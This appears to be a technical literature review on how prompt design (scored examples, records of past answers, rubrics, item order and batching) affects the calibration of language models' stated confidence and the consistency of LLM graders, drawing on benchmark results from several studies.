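Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, used examples that showed directly which kinds of question the model gets wrong. They wrote 21 kinds of arithmetic task, such as addition, rounding and finding remainders, and split them further by the size and format of the numbers. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did well on some and badly on others. Each example gave a question, GPT-3's answer and a confidence equal to GPT-3's success rate on that type of question. In one example, GPT-3 correctly rounds 57,368 to 57,400, but the confidence is 19% because GPT-3 usually got that kind of rounding wrong.

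In their main experiment, they fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 such examples, all of them addition, subtraction and similar tasks. They then tested it on two other sets, one with multiplication and division and one with questions that have several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. They also ran the model without fine-tuning, giving it between 1 and 50 examples in the prompt. Its scores started out clearly uncalibrated, began to improve at 25 examples, and at 50 were almost as well calibrated as the fine-tuned model's.

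However, the fine-tuned model is a modest standard. On the questions with several correct answers, its Brier score was 0.220, compared with 0.341 for always stating the single confidence that worked best on the training questions. On multiplication and division, it scored 0.155, compared with 0.153 for the constant confidence. The fine-tuned model was also underconfident on the questions with several correct answers. GPT-3's median accuracy across task types was 65% on these questions and 21% on the training tasks, so the model had apparently learned an overall success rate that didn't apply to the new questions.

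Lin and colleagues doubt that fifty examples could teach GPT-3 new signs of difficulty, since fifty sums cover only a tiny fraction of the tasks and difficulty levels. They think it more likely that the model already represented something about difficulty and that the examples helped it identify the task. This version of GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, so some of the early improvement may come only from learning what kind of number to write. Lin and colleagues plotted calibration curves for the runs with examples but did not report AUROC, so it is hard to say how much better the scores became at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

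Two features of the setup make the result look better than it is. The confidence was an average over GPT-3's five most likely tokens, weighted by their probabilities, rather than the number it wrote. The prompt also contained newly drawn examples for every question, because with a fixed set the model tended to copy the most recent example. Drawing new examples changes the copied number from question to question, but it doesn't prevent copying in any single prompt. A model that copies will give the same answer a different score depending on which example came last, so the score fails the stability condition.

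Current chat models can answer a request for a percentage without examples. By 2024 it was clear that the reliability of stated confidence depends strongly on how the request is phrased, and that some prompts produce well-calibrated scores without any training. A test of the examples' effect therefore has to keep the rest of the prompt the same.

### Three examples on two sets of questions

Yang and colleagues asked three open models to state, before answering each question, how likely they were to get it right. The prompt included a small rubric that ran from "almost no chance" for 0 to 0.1 up to "almost certain" for 0.9 to 1.0, so the models had guidance on the scale even without examples. In a second run, they added three examples to the prompt, taken from the training questions of the same dataset.

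The target was not the outcome of a single answer. Each model answered every question 100 times, and the Brier score here is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence and the share of the 100 answers that were right. A perfect forecaster would score 0. The last column gives the score for always stating the model's average success rate. It can be worked out from the published results for random guessing. If confidence is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the expected score is

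$$\tfrac{1}{3} - \bar a + \bar a^2 + \sigma^2$$

where $\bar a$ is the average success rate and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the success rates between questions. Always stating $\bar a$ gives a score of $\sigma^2$.

| | No examples | Three examples | Always stating the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Olmo-3-7B | 0.272 | 0.280 | 0.191 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B | 0.246 | 0.272 | 0.192 |
| TriviaQA, gpt-oss-20b | 0.120 | 0.122 | 0.158 |
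| GSM8K, Olmo-3-7B | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.041 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| GSM8K, gpt-oss-20b | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.027 |

The examples made all three models' confidence scores slightly worse on trivia (TriviaQA) and slightly better on school mathematics (GSM8K). On GSM8K, the scores from Olmo and Qwen were worse than the constant without examples, and the examples brought them closer to it but not past it, as one would expect if the models had learned only that they nearly always succeed. On TriviaQA, both models' scores were already much worse than the constant, and the examples widened the gap. The scores from gpt-oss-20b beat the constant on both sets, and the examples barely changed them.

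The difference may arise because three results are weak evidence of overall accuracy unless the model is nearly always right. Qwen3-8B answers about 94% of GSM8K questions correctly, so three past answers will usually all be right and justify high confidence. It answers about 60% of TriviaQA questions correctly, so three past answers would all be right in about 22% of draws, which might lead the model to state too much confidence. This explanation assumes that the examples reflected the model's own results. Most of the changes are also so small that a different choice of three examples might reverse them.

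Only Brier scores are available for this test, so it can't show whether the examples changed the order of the confidence scores. But it does show that a few examples don't reliably help, at least for these small models.

*Influences on LLM Calibration* (Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2025) trained a small separate model to read a question and an answer and predict whether the answer was right. The study compared four styles of prompt on 12 models and found that this predictor did best when the answers came from prompts with examples. It measured stated confidence only with a separate prompt that had no examples, so it contains no evidence on whether examples improve stated confidence.

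The study does have results for token probabilities. With examples in the prompt, the ECE of Gemma 2 27B's answer probabilities fell from 0.447 to 0.235, and that of Llama 3 70B's fell from 0.458 to 0.336. Although ECE improved, the probabilities became less useful for choosing which answers to keep. On a measure that averages the accuracy of the retained answers over all possible cutoffs, Gemma's score fell from 0.713 to 0.584 and Llama's from 0.747 to 0.532. Examples also change the answers themselves, and this measure drops when accuracy drops, so unlike AUROC it doesn't isolate how well the probabilities rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

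### A record of fifty scored answers

A longer record gives a more reliable picture of overall accuracy than three examples. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *REHEARSE*, have a model play a game of 50 rounds and then put the results in front of every later question. In each round, the model answers a TruthfulQA question with four options and states a confidence $c$ between 25% and 99%. It then receives points:

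$$\text{right: } 30\,\log_2(4c) \qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } 30\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{4(1-c)}{3}\right)$$

A confidence of 25%, equivalent to a random guess, gives zero points whether the answer is right or wrong. A confidence of 90% gives 55 points for a right answer and −87 for a wrong one. At 99%, a right answer gives 60 points, only five more, but a wrong one loses 187.

This scoring rule is strictly proper, which means the model gets its highest expected score only by stating its actual chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, stating 90 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 55 − 0.3 × 87, or about 13 points, while stating 70 gives 0.7 × 45 − 0.3 × 40, or about 19.

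For each round, the record lists the letter the model chose, its confidence, the correct letter and the points. It also gives the running total score, accuracy and average confidence, with a verdict such as "You are currently overconfident." In one round of the sample record, Llama 3.1 8B chose B with 80% confidence when the correct answer was A, and lost 57 points. Over all 50 rounds, it was right 65% of the time with an average confidence of 83%. The full record adds about 1,500 to 3,000 tokens to every prompt, which also includes an instruction to adjust if confidence was too high or too low.

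The sample record shows that the model was wrong at 80% confidence in the first round, but it doesn't include the questions. A model can learn from this record how to use the scale and how often it is right overall, but not which questions it gets wrong.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B, gpt-oss-20B and OpenAI's o3-mini. They used MMLU-Pro, TriviaQA and GSM8K, with 500 questions from each and five repetitions. The full method also asks the model to think step by step before answering, and they ran each of the two parts separately. These are the averages over all models and datasets:

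| Prompt | Right | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.641 |
| With the record | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.288 | 0.658 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.176 | 0.692 |
| With both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.166 | 0.677 |

The method reduces ECE by 58%, from 0.311 to 0.130. Reasoning alone achieves four fifths of that reduction, largely by making the answers more accurate. When a model always states close to 100% confidence, its ECE is roughly its share of wrong answers, so each extra right answer lowers ECE even if the confidence scores don't change. On average, reasoning raised accuracy by 14.3 percentage points and lowered ECE by 0.145. The clearest case is Gemma on GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 29.8% to 95.4% and ECE fell from 0.689 to 0.035. The plain prompt was a weak baseline for mathematics because it asked for an answer and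 a confidence in a fixed format, which left little room for working.

TriviaQA shows the record's effect more clearly, because reasoning hardly changed accuracy there. The average ECE of the four models was 0.177 with the plain prompt, 0.172 with reasoning, 0.152 with the record and 0.118 with both. So the record improves calibration, apparently by more when the model also reasons.

### Better calibration with a worse order

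The average AUROC rose slightly, from 0.641 to 0.658, when the record was added to the plain prompt, but this average combines two opposite results.

| AUROC | Plain question | With the record | With reasoning | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.565 | 0.606 | 0.656 | 0.652 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.558 | 0.651 | 0.663 | 0.672 |
| o3-mini | 0.720 | 0.684 | 0.712 | 0.684 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.736 | 0.701 |

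Adding the record to the plain prompt raised AUROC on all three datasets for Llama and Gemma and lowered it on all three for o3-mini and gpt-oss-20B. Many of these changes are about as large as the variation between repetitions, but they are consistent across datasets, so chance is unlikely to explain them. ECE improved for all four models, so for o3-mini and gpt-oss-20B the record made the scores better calibrated on average but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. When the models also reasoned, the record lowered AUROC for three of the four.

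A correction that exactly preserved the order of the scores would have left AUROC unchanged, but a model told that it is overconfident doesn't apply a formula. It may take 5 points off one answer and 20 off another, and if the difference is unrelated to which answer is more doubtful, the order gets worse. The scores of o3-mini and gpt-oss-20B were already ordered fairly well, so they had room to get worse. Those of Llama and Gemma were close to guessing at which answers were right, and on GSM8K Gemma's average confidence was close to 99% although it got most of the questions wrong. For a model like that, moving the scores away from the top of the scale may be enough to reveal doubts that they had hidden. This seems a better explanation than that Llama and Gemma learned where they go wrong, because the record contained no questions.

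In a separate test with Llama and Gemma, ten rounds of the game often worked about as well as fifty. For Llama on GSM8K, ECE was 0.077 after ten rounds and 0.106 after fifty. On MMLU-Pro it was 0.324 after ten, 0.329 after fifty and 0.382 after a hundred. Gemma on GSM8K was an exception, with an ECE of 0.055 after ten rounds and 0.014 after fifty. If the models were extracting detailed information from the record, more rounds should have helped more consistently. These results also suggest that the models are simply learning to lower their scores, which they can do from ten rounds.

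The scoring rule also seems to matter little. Fang and colleagues compared it with a simpler rule that awards $c - \tfrac14$ points for a right answer and deducts the same number for a wrong one. They describe this rule as strictly proper too, but it rewards exaggeration, like a penalty based on plain distance. A player with a 60% chance of being right does best by stating maximum confidence. Yet records from this game worked almost as well, with an average ECE only 0.011 higher. The comparison was meant to test a milder penalty, but it is better evidence that the incentive contributes little. Under either rule, the record shows accuracy, average confidence and a verdict on the difference. A shorter prompt that gave just those figures might do as well, but the study doesn't test one.

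Using a record from one set of questions on another is also risky. TruthfulQA questions are written to invite mistakes, so a record based on them may make a model's stated confidence too low on other questions. On GSM8K, gpt-oss-20B was nearly perfectly calibrated with the plain prompt (ECE 0.011), but adding the record raised its ECE to 0.049, although its accuracy hardly changed. The method also depends more on labelled data than Fang and colleagues suggest, because someone has to know the answers to the 50 questions in the game. If those questions came from the user's own field, the record would at least give the model's overall accuracy in that field.

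### Examples that resemble the question

To show a model which questions it gets wrong, the prompt has to include past questions, some of them similar to the new one. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tried this with graders that judge another model's answers. They stored thousands of one model's past answers, each marked right or wrong. For every new answer, a search program added the five most similar cases to the prompt. The grader analysed the new answer and could consider how the model had done on those cases. It then stated the probability that the answer was right, which can be checked against an answer key.

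| Grader | Answers being judged | AUROC without examples | AUROC with five | ECE without examples | ECE with five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 0.833 | 0.862 | 0.161 | 0.103 |
| Qwen3-32B | Gemma 3 27B, MMLU | 0.725 | 0.796 | 0.166 | 0.119 |
| Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.856 | 0.877 | 0.151 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3-32B | Gemma 3 27B, TriviaQA | 0.747 | 0.785 | 0.154 | 0.128 |
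| Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 0.805 | 0.785 | 0.160 | 0.166 |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 27B, MMLU | 0.738 | 0.726 | 0.160 | 0.155 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.821 | 0.855 | 0.136 | 0.119 |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 27B, TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.755 | 0.158 | 0.145 |

With the larger grader, both measures improved in all four comparisons. The smaller grader benefited on TriviaQA but not on MMLU, where its AUROC fell slightly. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a grader needs a certain level of ability to use such examples.

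The same paper also reports a correction that preserves the order of the scores. A specially trained grader, moved from MMLU to TriviaQA, had an ECE of 0.105 and an AUROC of 0.896. Fitting the correction to 5% of the TriviaQA data lowered ECE to 0.031 and left AUROC unchanged. The five similar cases, by contrast, changed the order of the scores.

It is less certain that the graders learned about the other model's weaknesses. A past question on nearly the same subject, with an answer marked as right, also gives the grader a fact it may have lacked. If the new question is about the capital of a Brazilian state and a retrieved case correctly names that capital, the grader can check the answer without any information about how good the other model is at geography. Comparing similar questions that reveal no useful facts with random ones would help separate the two explanations. The distinction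 may not matter to someone who only wants to know which answers to trust, but a gain that comes from facts in the retrieved cases will disappear where the stored answers contain no relevant facts.

It is not known whether a model rating its own answers would benefit as much. It might, because Xiao and colleagues found little sign that models have special knowledge of their own correctness. In a test of five small models without any training or examples, Qwen3-8B predicted the correctness of the other four models' answers better than those models did. For Gemma 3 4B's answers, the AUROC was 0.822 with Qwen3-8B as the judge and 0.587 with Gemma. If a model knows little more about its own correctness than another model does, it should also be able to use the same evidence. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models tend to give an answer a higher score when it is presented as their own.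 For the same reason, a model might discount a record of its past failures.

Retrieved examples can also make scores harder to compare across queries, because each question gets different examples and so each score comes from a different prompt. This does no harm if the model uses the examples only as evidence about the question. But if it also copies a number or a verdict from the last example, as GPT-3 tended to, then part of the difference between an 80 and a 90 comes from which examples the search program happened to find. One could measure this effect by rating the same answer several times, each time with a different set of examples equally similar to the question, and seeing how much the score changes.

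## Rubrics and scored examples when a model grades answers

Most tests of rubrics and scored examples use models that grade texts. Some of their results should carry over to stated confidence, because a grader asked for a score from 1 to 10 also has to decide what a 7 means and writes its number token by token. Graders can score too high, much as models can be overconfident. In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash graded 100 chatbot conversations, and its scores were on average 0.17 too high on a scale from 0 to 1.

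Evidence that a prompt improves a grader's scores is harder to apply to confidence scores, because a quality score can't be checked against how often answers are right. Researchers instead check whether the grader picks the better of several answers, orders texts as people do, or agrees with other graders. A scored example could improve all of these results without helping a model estimate its chance of being right. Graders also often see an official answer, which a model rating its own answer normally doesn't have.

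### One scored example per query

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, added a scored reference example to the prompt to keep the grader's scale consistent across queries. They used 1,753 queries from RewardBench 2, each with one correct answer and three worse ones. GPT-5.4 saw one answer at a time and scored it from 1 to 10. It succeeded on a query only if the correct answer scored higher than all three others.

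For each query, they picked another query at random from the same category, such as mathematics or safety, and had GPT-5.4 score one of its answers. They then included that query, answer and score in the prompt for all four answers to the original query. The prompt could include a good answer, a bad one, one of each, or an answer from another category.

| Example in the prompt | One score per answer | Average of eight scores |
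|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Good answer | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Bad answer | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| From another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

The examples raised accuracy by about one to two points, with a margin of error of about two points on the baseline. An example from another category helped as much as a good answer from the same category, so the benefit probably has little to do with the subject. The examples no longer helped once the team averaged eight scores per answer. Lail and Markham's explanation is that an example makes single scores slightly less noisy, while averaging reduces the noise much more.

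The test doesn't measure whether scores are comparable between queries, although that was the reason for adding the example. Suppose the score of answer $i$ to query $q$ is the sum of its quality $v_{qi}$, a shift $b_q$ that affects every answer to that query, and noise $e_{qi}$. The difference between two answers to the same query is

$$s_{qi} - s_{qj} = (v_{qi} - v_{qj}) + (e_{qi} - e_{qj})$$

and the shift cancels. If GPT-5.4 scored every answer to one query two points too high, it would still pick the same winner. For answers to two different queries, $q$ and $r$, the difference also contains $b_q - b_r$, which is exactly what a steadier scale should reduce. The test would give the same result whether the examples reduced these shifts or made them larger.

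They could well have made them larger, because each query got a different example. The example's score also came from the grader itself. If GPT-5.4 scored the example too high, the prompt presented that inflated score as the standard. A fixed set of human-scored examples would be a better way to give every query the same reference points.

Averaging several scores per answer had a much larger effect than the examples. Averaging three scores raised GPT-5.4's accuracy to 78.4%, and averaging eight raised it to 81.5% at five times the cost. With eight scores, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini went from 64.8% to 79.2%, and GPT-5.4 nano from 52.3% to 71.4%. Averaging also raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1% at temperature 0, where a model should choose its most likely token every time, so the scores must have varied between runs.

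Much of this gain depends on the strict rule for ties. With one score per answer, 20.4% of queries ended in a tie, compared with 4.5% with eight. If each tie counted as half a success, the baseline would be about 82% and the average of eight about 84%, though these estimates are rough because some ties may involve three answers or leave out the correct one. Averaging still helps someone who must pick a single answer, but it improves the grader's underlying judgement less than the ten-point gain suggests.

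A one-sentence criterion for each category, which is a very small rubric, improved accuracy more than the scored example did. Accuracy rose from 71.7% to 74.7% with one score per answer and from 81.5% to 83.6% with eight. But the same criterion can help one grader and hurt another. The criterion for mathematics was to check the logic, the steps and the final answer. With one score per answer, it raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on mathematics from 61.2% to 73.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 75.3% to 68.1%. With eight scores, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 75.3%.

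### Comparing answers to different queries

A direct test of comparability would have a model score answers to many queries twice, once with the same scored examples in every prompt and once without them, and compare both sets of scores with human scores. Two studies come close to this.

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B rate how well texts followed their instructions. There were 50 instructions with five texts each, and experts had rated all 250 texts from 1 to 5. In one condition, the prompt included three examples, scored 5, 3 and 1. The team measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is based on how often the model and the experts put a pair of texts in the same order. It is 1 if they always do and 0 if their orderings are unrelated.

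With the examples, τ rose from 0.536 to 0.585 for GPT-4o and from 0.470 to 0.578 for Llama, but neither gain was statistically significant. The 250 texts form 31,125 pairs, and only 500 of these are for the same instruction. If the team computed τ over all the texts at once, as its description suggests, over 98% of the comparisons were between different queries, and τ would be an indirect test of whether the scores rank texts correctly across queries. A rise could come from scores that are more comparable across queries or from less noise in each score, as in Lail and Markham's test. Checking whether τ rose as much among texts for the same instruction would help to separate these explanations.

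Rao and Callison-Burch measured how often ratings were exactly correct, rather than whether they were in the right order. Three models graded 80 of the chatbot conversations on six criteria, normally with three scored examples in the prompt. Without the examples, the share of exactly correct ratings fell by 0.6 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.7 for GPT-5.4 nano, and rose by 2.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. Each condition ran only once, and Llama's ratings agreed with the reference ratings no better than chance, so its result is weak evidence. A language model generated both the conversations and the reference ratings. Together, the two studies suggest that scored examples may make a capable grader's scores slightly more comparable across queries, but the effect is too small and uncertain to rely on.

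*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) approaches the problem through item response theory, the statistical method that examination boards use to put results from different test papers on one scale. The grader scores each document found by a search from −5 to +5, using a prompt that describes what each range means. A document scored 4 or above, for example, should answer the query completely. Under the same prompt, the gap between two scores should reflect how sure the grader is that one document is better, with a gap of at least 1 for a confident preference. These two instructions can conflict. If two documents both answer the query completely but one is clearly better, their scores must be at least 1 point apart within a range only 1 point wide.

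### Which examples, and how many

The choice of examples affects the scores as much as the decision to use any. In *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026), Llama models scored candidates' answers to an interview question. One low-scoring, one medium and one high-scoring example raised agreement with human scores from 0.215 to 0.363, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Using only high-scoring examples reinforced the models' tendency to score too high, while using only low-scoring ones left the top of the scale undefined. With four or more examples, the scores moved towards that of the last example, much as GPT-3 copied the most recent confidence score in its prompt. These agreement figures come from a single interview question, so they don't show whether the examples would make scores comparable between questions.

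*AltRA-Test* (2026) varied the number of examples from zero to fifteen on five datasets. In most cases, results changed little beyond three to five examples, although two Gemini models kept improving up to fifteen on one dataset.

Another test in *Autorubric* is closer to stated confidence, because each of the grader's decisions was either right or wrong. Gemini 3 Flash checked students' chemistry answers against yes-or-no criteria, and teaching assistants had already judged the same answers on the same criteria. Five examples with correct decisions raised accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7% on 819 decisions. The examples corrected 54 decisions but made 32 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 22. The result is less certain than it would be with 819 independent decisions, because several decisions concern the same student's answer. A small model trained on this task in an earlier study reached 86.8%.

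Rao and Callison-Burch balanced the example decisions so that the grader would not infer from them how often answers meet a criterion. With self-rated confidence, by contrast, the model's overall accuracy was the most useful information in a record of past answers. A grader's examples are usually hand-picked, so the share of good answers among them does not help predict whether the next answer is good. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tests this risk by raising the share of "yes" verdicts among four examples from 25% to 75%, and describes the resulting bias as "directional, not symmetric".

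Examples can also appear to help for a reason unrelated to their content. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) averaged five scores per article, using different examples for each score. Scores for the same article varied more than they did without examples. The study suggests that this variation may explain the apparent improvement, because averaging works better when the scores don't all repeat the same error. If so, any harmless variation in the prompt might work as well.

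### What a rubric contributes

A rubric can contain descriptions of the levels, separate criteria, background information and an official answer. Huynh and colleagues compared several versions of an essay rubric that scores criteria such as organisation and word choice separately. For the edited version, they added three scored essays and some context, and asked the model about each criterion in a separate call.

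GPT-4o's scores agreed better with human scores on all 13 criteria when it used this edited version than when it used the original rubric in a single call. The largest gain was on word choice in the first of three essay tasks, where τ rose from 0.439 to 0.554. For Llama, the separate calls seem to have mattered more than the examples. On the same essay task, adding examples and context to the separate calls significantly lowered agreement on three of the five criteria. For word choice, τ fell from 0.547 to 0.507.

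Longer sets of examples gave mixed results. The original rubrics for an overall essay score contained 10 to 18 scored essays. When the team cut these to three, GPT-4o's agreement with people fell from 0.437 to 0.387 on one task and rose from 0.629 to 0.644 on another. The longer set included explanations for its scores for the first task but not the second, so the explanations may have been more useful than the number of essays. None of these results shows that the scores were at the right level, because τ stays the same if a grader scores every essay one point too high.

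The most useful part of a rubric may be the official answer. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested this with twelve questions from Taiwanese examinations. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, graded the same answers with the full rubric, with only the official answer, and with neither. The study measures reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

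$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{graders}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

A reliability of 1 means that it makes no difference who does the grading. Reliability was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer, so removing the criteria and levels had no measurable effect. When the official answer was also removed, reliability fell to 0.628 and the average score rose by 0.074 of full marks.

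The loss was greatest on questions where the graders needed the official answer to spot mistakes. Without it, the gaps between good and bad answers on those questions shrank to about a third. The gaps stayed the same on a mathematics question and one civics question, which the graders could work out for themselves. The amount of reasoning also began to matter, because the graders now had to solve the question before judging the answer.

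A model rating its own answer is in the same position as a grader who doesn't have the official answer. A confidence rubric therefore can't include the official answer, which is the most effective part of a grading rubric. It can include descriptions of the levels, but these made no measurable difference in this test.

The test is small, though, with twelve questions and a single round of grading. Only three of the twelve are essay questions with no official answer, so the test gives little evidence about the kind of text where descriptions of the levels might help most. The six model-written essays got nearly the same scores whatever the graders saw.

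Reliability also depends on how much scores vary between answers. On six other questions, most of them free writing, reliability was only 0.466, although the graders disagreed no more in absolute terms than on questions with detailed rubrics. They gave every answer much the same score, so even small disagreements made up a large part of the variation.

Rubrics written for a single query can also make grading more specific. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compared rubrics that physicians wrote for individual medical questions with general rubrics shared across many questions. Graders from the Qwen family preferred good answers to bad ones more often when they had the specific rubric. With the general rubrics, both answers often met the same criteria and tied. However, the comparison favours the specific rubrics, because a model wrote the bad answers to fit the rubrics of other, randomly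 chosen questions, and such answers are likely to fail a rubric specific to the question being graded.

Query-specific rubrics can also make scores less comparable between queries, even when they improve the ranking of answers to a single query. If one rubric awards most of its points for basic safety advice and another for a rare diagnosis, a score of 70% means something different on each. A general rubric uses the same criteria for every query, though a grader may still apply them more strictly to some queries than to others.

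### Changing the order or the labels

A grader should give an answer the same score whether the rubric lists its levels from 1 to 5 or from 5 to 1. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) began with a grading prompt for a financial assistant. When the researchers added one example of a 4-point answer, the scores of unrelated answers changed. They then tested five graders on four datasets, changing the grading prompts but not the descriptions of the levels. The table shows the share of scores that changed for two of the graders on BiGGen Bench, one of the datasets.

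| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Levels listed from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 46.2% |
| Levels listed in random order | 22.6% | 34.9% |
| Letters instead of numbers | 18.2% | 30.5% |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 33.0% |
| Reference answer worth 5 points added | 45.5% | 36.5% |

Most changes were small. Reversing the levels moved GPT-4o's scores by an average of 0.29 points on the five-point scale. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Li and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to prevent this, but Lail and Markham found that scores can vary even then, and Li and colleagues did not compare repeated runs of the same prompt.

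Changing the prompt can change scores without making them worse. With the levels reversed, GPT-4o's scores on this dataset agreed slightly better with human scores (the rank correlation rose from 0.567 to 0.584). Adding a reference answer worth full marks changed the most scores for GPT-4o but was also among the most accurate options, which fits Lin's result on official answers. Reference answers with scores from 1 to 4 were riskier, because several graders tended to give the new answer a similar score. Adding a reference answer may therefore improve scores, but the new scores aren't directly comparable with those from a prompt without one.

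The direction of the order effect depends on the model. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, listed the five score levels in ten orders, so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A grader that ignored position would choose each one 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8% of the time. The larger GPT-OSS-120B chose each position close to 20% of the time.

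The order of the criteria also affects the scores. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, moving a criterion to a different place in the list changed its average score by up to 0.8 points out of 5.

These shifts can change which answer wins. When Xu and colleagues compared scores from the usual order with averages over the ten orders, the highest-scoring of four answers differed on 15% to 41% of the prompts, depending on the grader and the dataset. Some of these changes are probably broken ties, because the usual order produces mostly whole numbers and the averages are finer. Even so, if a user relies on a single order, the winner in some close cases depends on an arbitrary choice of order.

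Two worked examples with scores, one at each end of the scale, reduced the measured strength of this position bias by about a third, from 0.377 to 0.249. An instruction to ignore the order had almost no effect. This is some of the better evidence that examples can make a grader use a scale more consistently, although it concerns changes to the rubric's layout, not differences between queries. The bias remained statistically significant in 11 of 12 combinations of grader and dataset.

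Averaging over different orders improved agreement with people more than repeating one order did. Three orders produced 70% of the improvement that all ten produced, while ten repetitions of the same order produced only 8%.

### Agreement among graders and agreement with people

If several graders disagree, the rubric may be unclear, and rewriting the unclear parts should help. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in *Agreement Without Alignment* with five graders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They split each rubric into short clauses, found the clauses on which the graders disagreed most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them. Where possible, they also added examples of texts that all the graders had passed or failed. The rewriting did not use human scores, so the team could later check the result against them.

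On news summaries, agreement among the graders rose from 0.577 to 0.646, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement between their average score and the experts' did not detectably change (0.501 before, 0.494 after). On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, the rewritten rubrics produced no clear gain on either measure.

As a control, the team rewrote the same number of other clauses in the same way. This hardly changed agreement among the graders on the summaries, but agreement with the experts was 0.516, slightly higher than after rewriting the clauses that had caused the disagreement. The difference could be chance, but it fits a simple explanation. If a clause has two possible readings, a rewrite can make all the graders apply the same one, but without human scores the editing model has no evidence of which reading the experts used.

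Graders can therefore agree closely with one another while all misreading the rubric in the same way. This also limits what Lin's figures show, because no human marker scored those answers. In its main test with full rubrics, that study did check both ends of the scale. Blank answers always got zero, and official answers averaged 99% of full marks. The study had no such check for the answers in between.

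## How other material in the prompt changes the score of the same content

A grading prompt often contains more than a rubric and the text to score. It may include other texts waiting for a grade, the score from an earlier round, or a long conversation about something else. This material doesn't change the quality of the text, so it shouldn't change the score. When it does, this is called a *context effect*, and the scores fail the stability condition for comparability. Most of the evidence again comes from graders, but some comes from models rating their own answers.

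### Grading twenty-five items at once

Users often put many items in one prompt so that they pay for the instructions only once. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, tested whether an item's grade depends on the other items in its batch. The items were 2,000 social media comments to rate for harm on five levels, 2,000 short science answers from students to grade as incorrect, partially correct or correct, and 2,000 reviews whose star rating the models had to predict. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters graded every item alone, then in batches of 25. Xie and Alanwar divided the items into batches at random three times, so each item had three different sets of neighbours. The models always chose the most likely token, so random sampling did not affect the grades.

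One science question asks how an organism's range of tolerance relates to its optimum condition, and the official answer is that the optimum lies within the range. A student wrote "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance", which the human marker accepted. Qwen3-4B also graded this answer as correct when it was given alone, with a probability of 0.97. In batches, the model graded it as partially correct when it was item 14 of one batch (1.00) and item 15 of another (0.85), but as correct when it was item 8 of a third (1.00). Renaming the items or rewording the instruction in the first batch made no difference. The model's token probabilities did not indicate that the grade depended on the batch.

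To count such changes, Xie and Alanwar turned each grade into a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a science answer is fully correct. For comments and science answers, a new random batch changed 11% to 22% of the decisions. Some decisions change after any edit to a prompt, so Xie and Alanwar also tested renaming the items and rewording the instruction. The more disruptive of these edits changed 4% to 8% of the decisions. In four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, a new batch changed 6% to 15%.

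The table shows four of the nine models. AUROC here compares the grades with human labels, such as whether the marker accepted an answer.

| Model and task | Decisions changed by a new batch | Changed by renaming or rewording | AUROC alone | AUROC in batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, comments | 13.3% | 4.6% | 0.781 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-4B, science answers | 12.9% | 4.7% | 0.796 | 0.805 |
| Granite 3.3 8B, comments | 15.7% | 5.9% | 0.824 | 0.834 |
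| Granite 3.3 8B, science answers | 21.7% | 8.4% | 0.717 | 0.686 |
| Gemma 4 31B, comments | 8.4% | 2.6% | 0.837 | 0.869 |
| Gemma 4 31B, science answers | 5.9% | 1.8% | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Qwen3-32B, comments | 14.6% | 5.5% | 0.760 | 0.815 |
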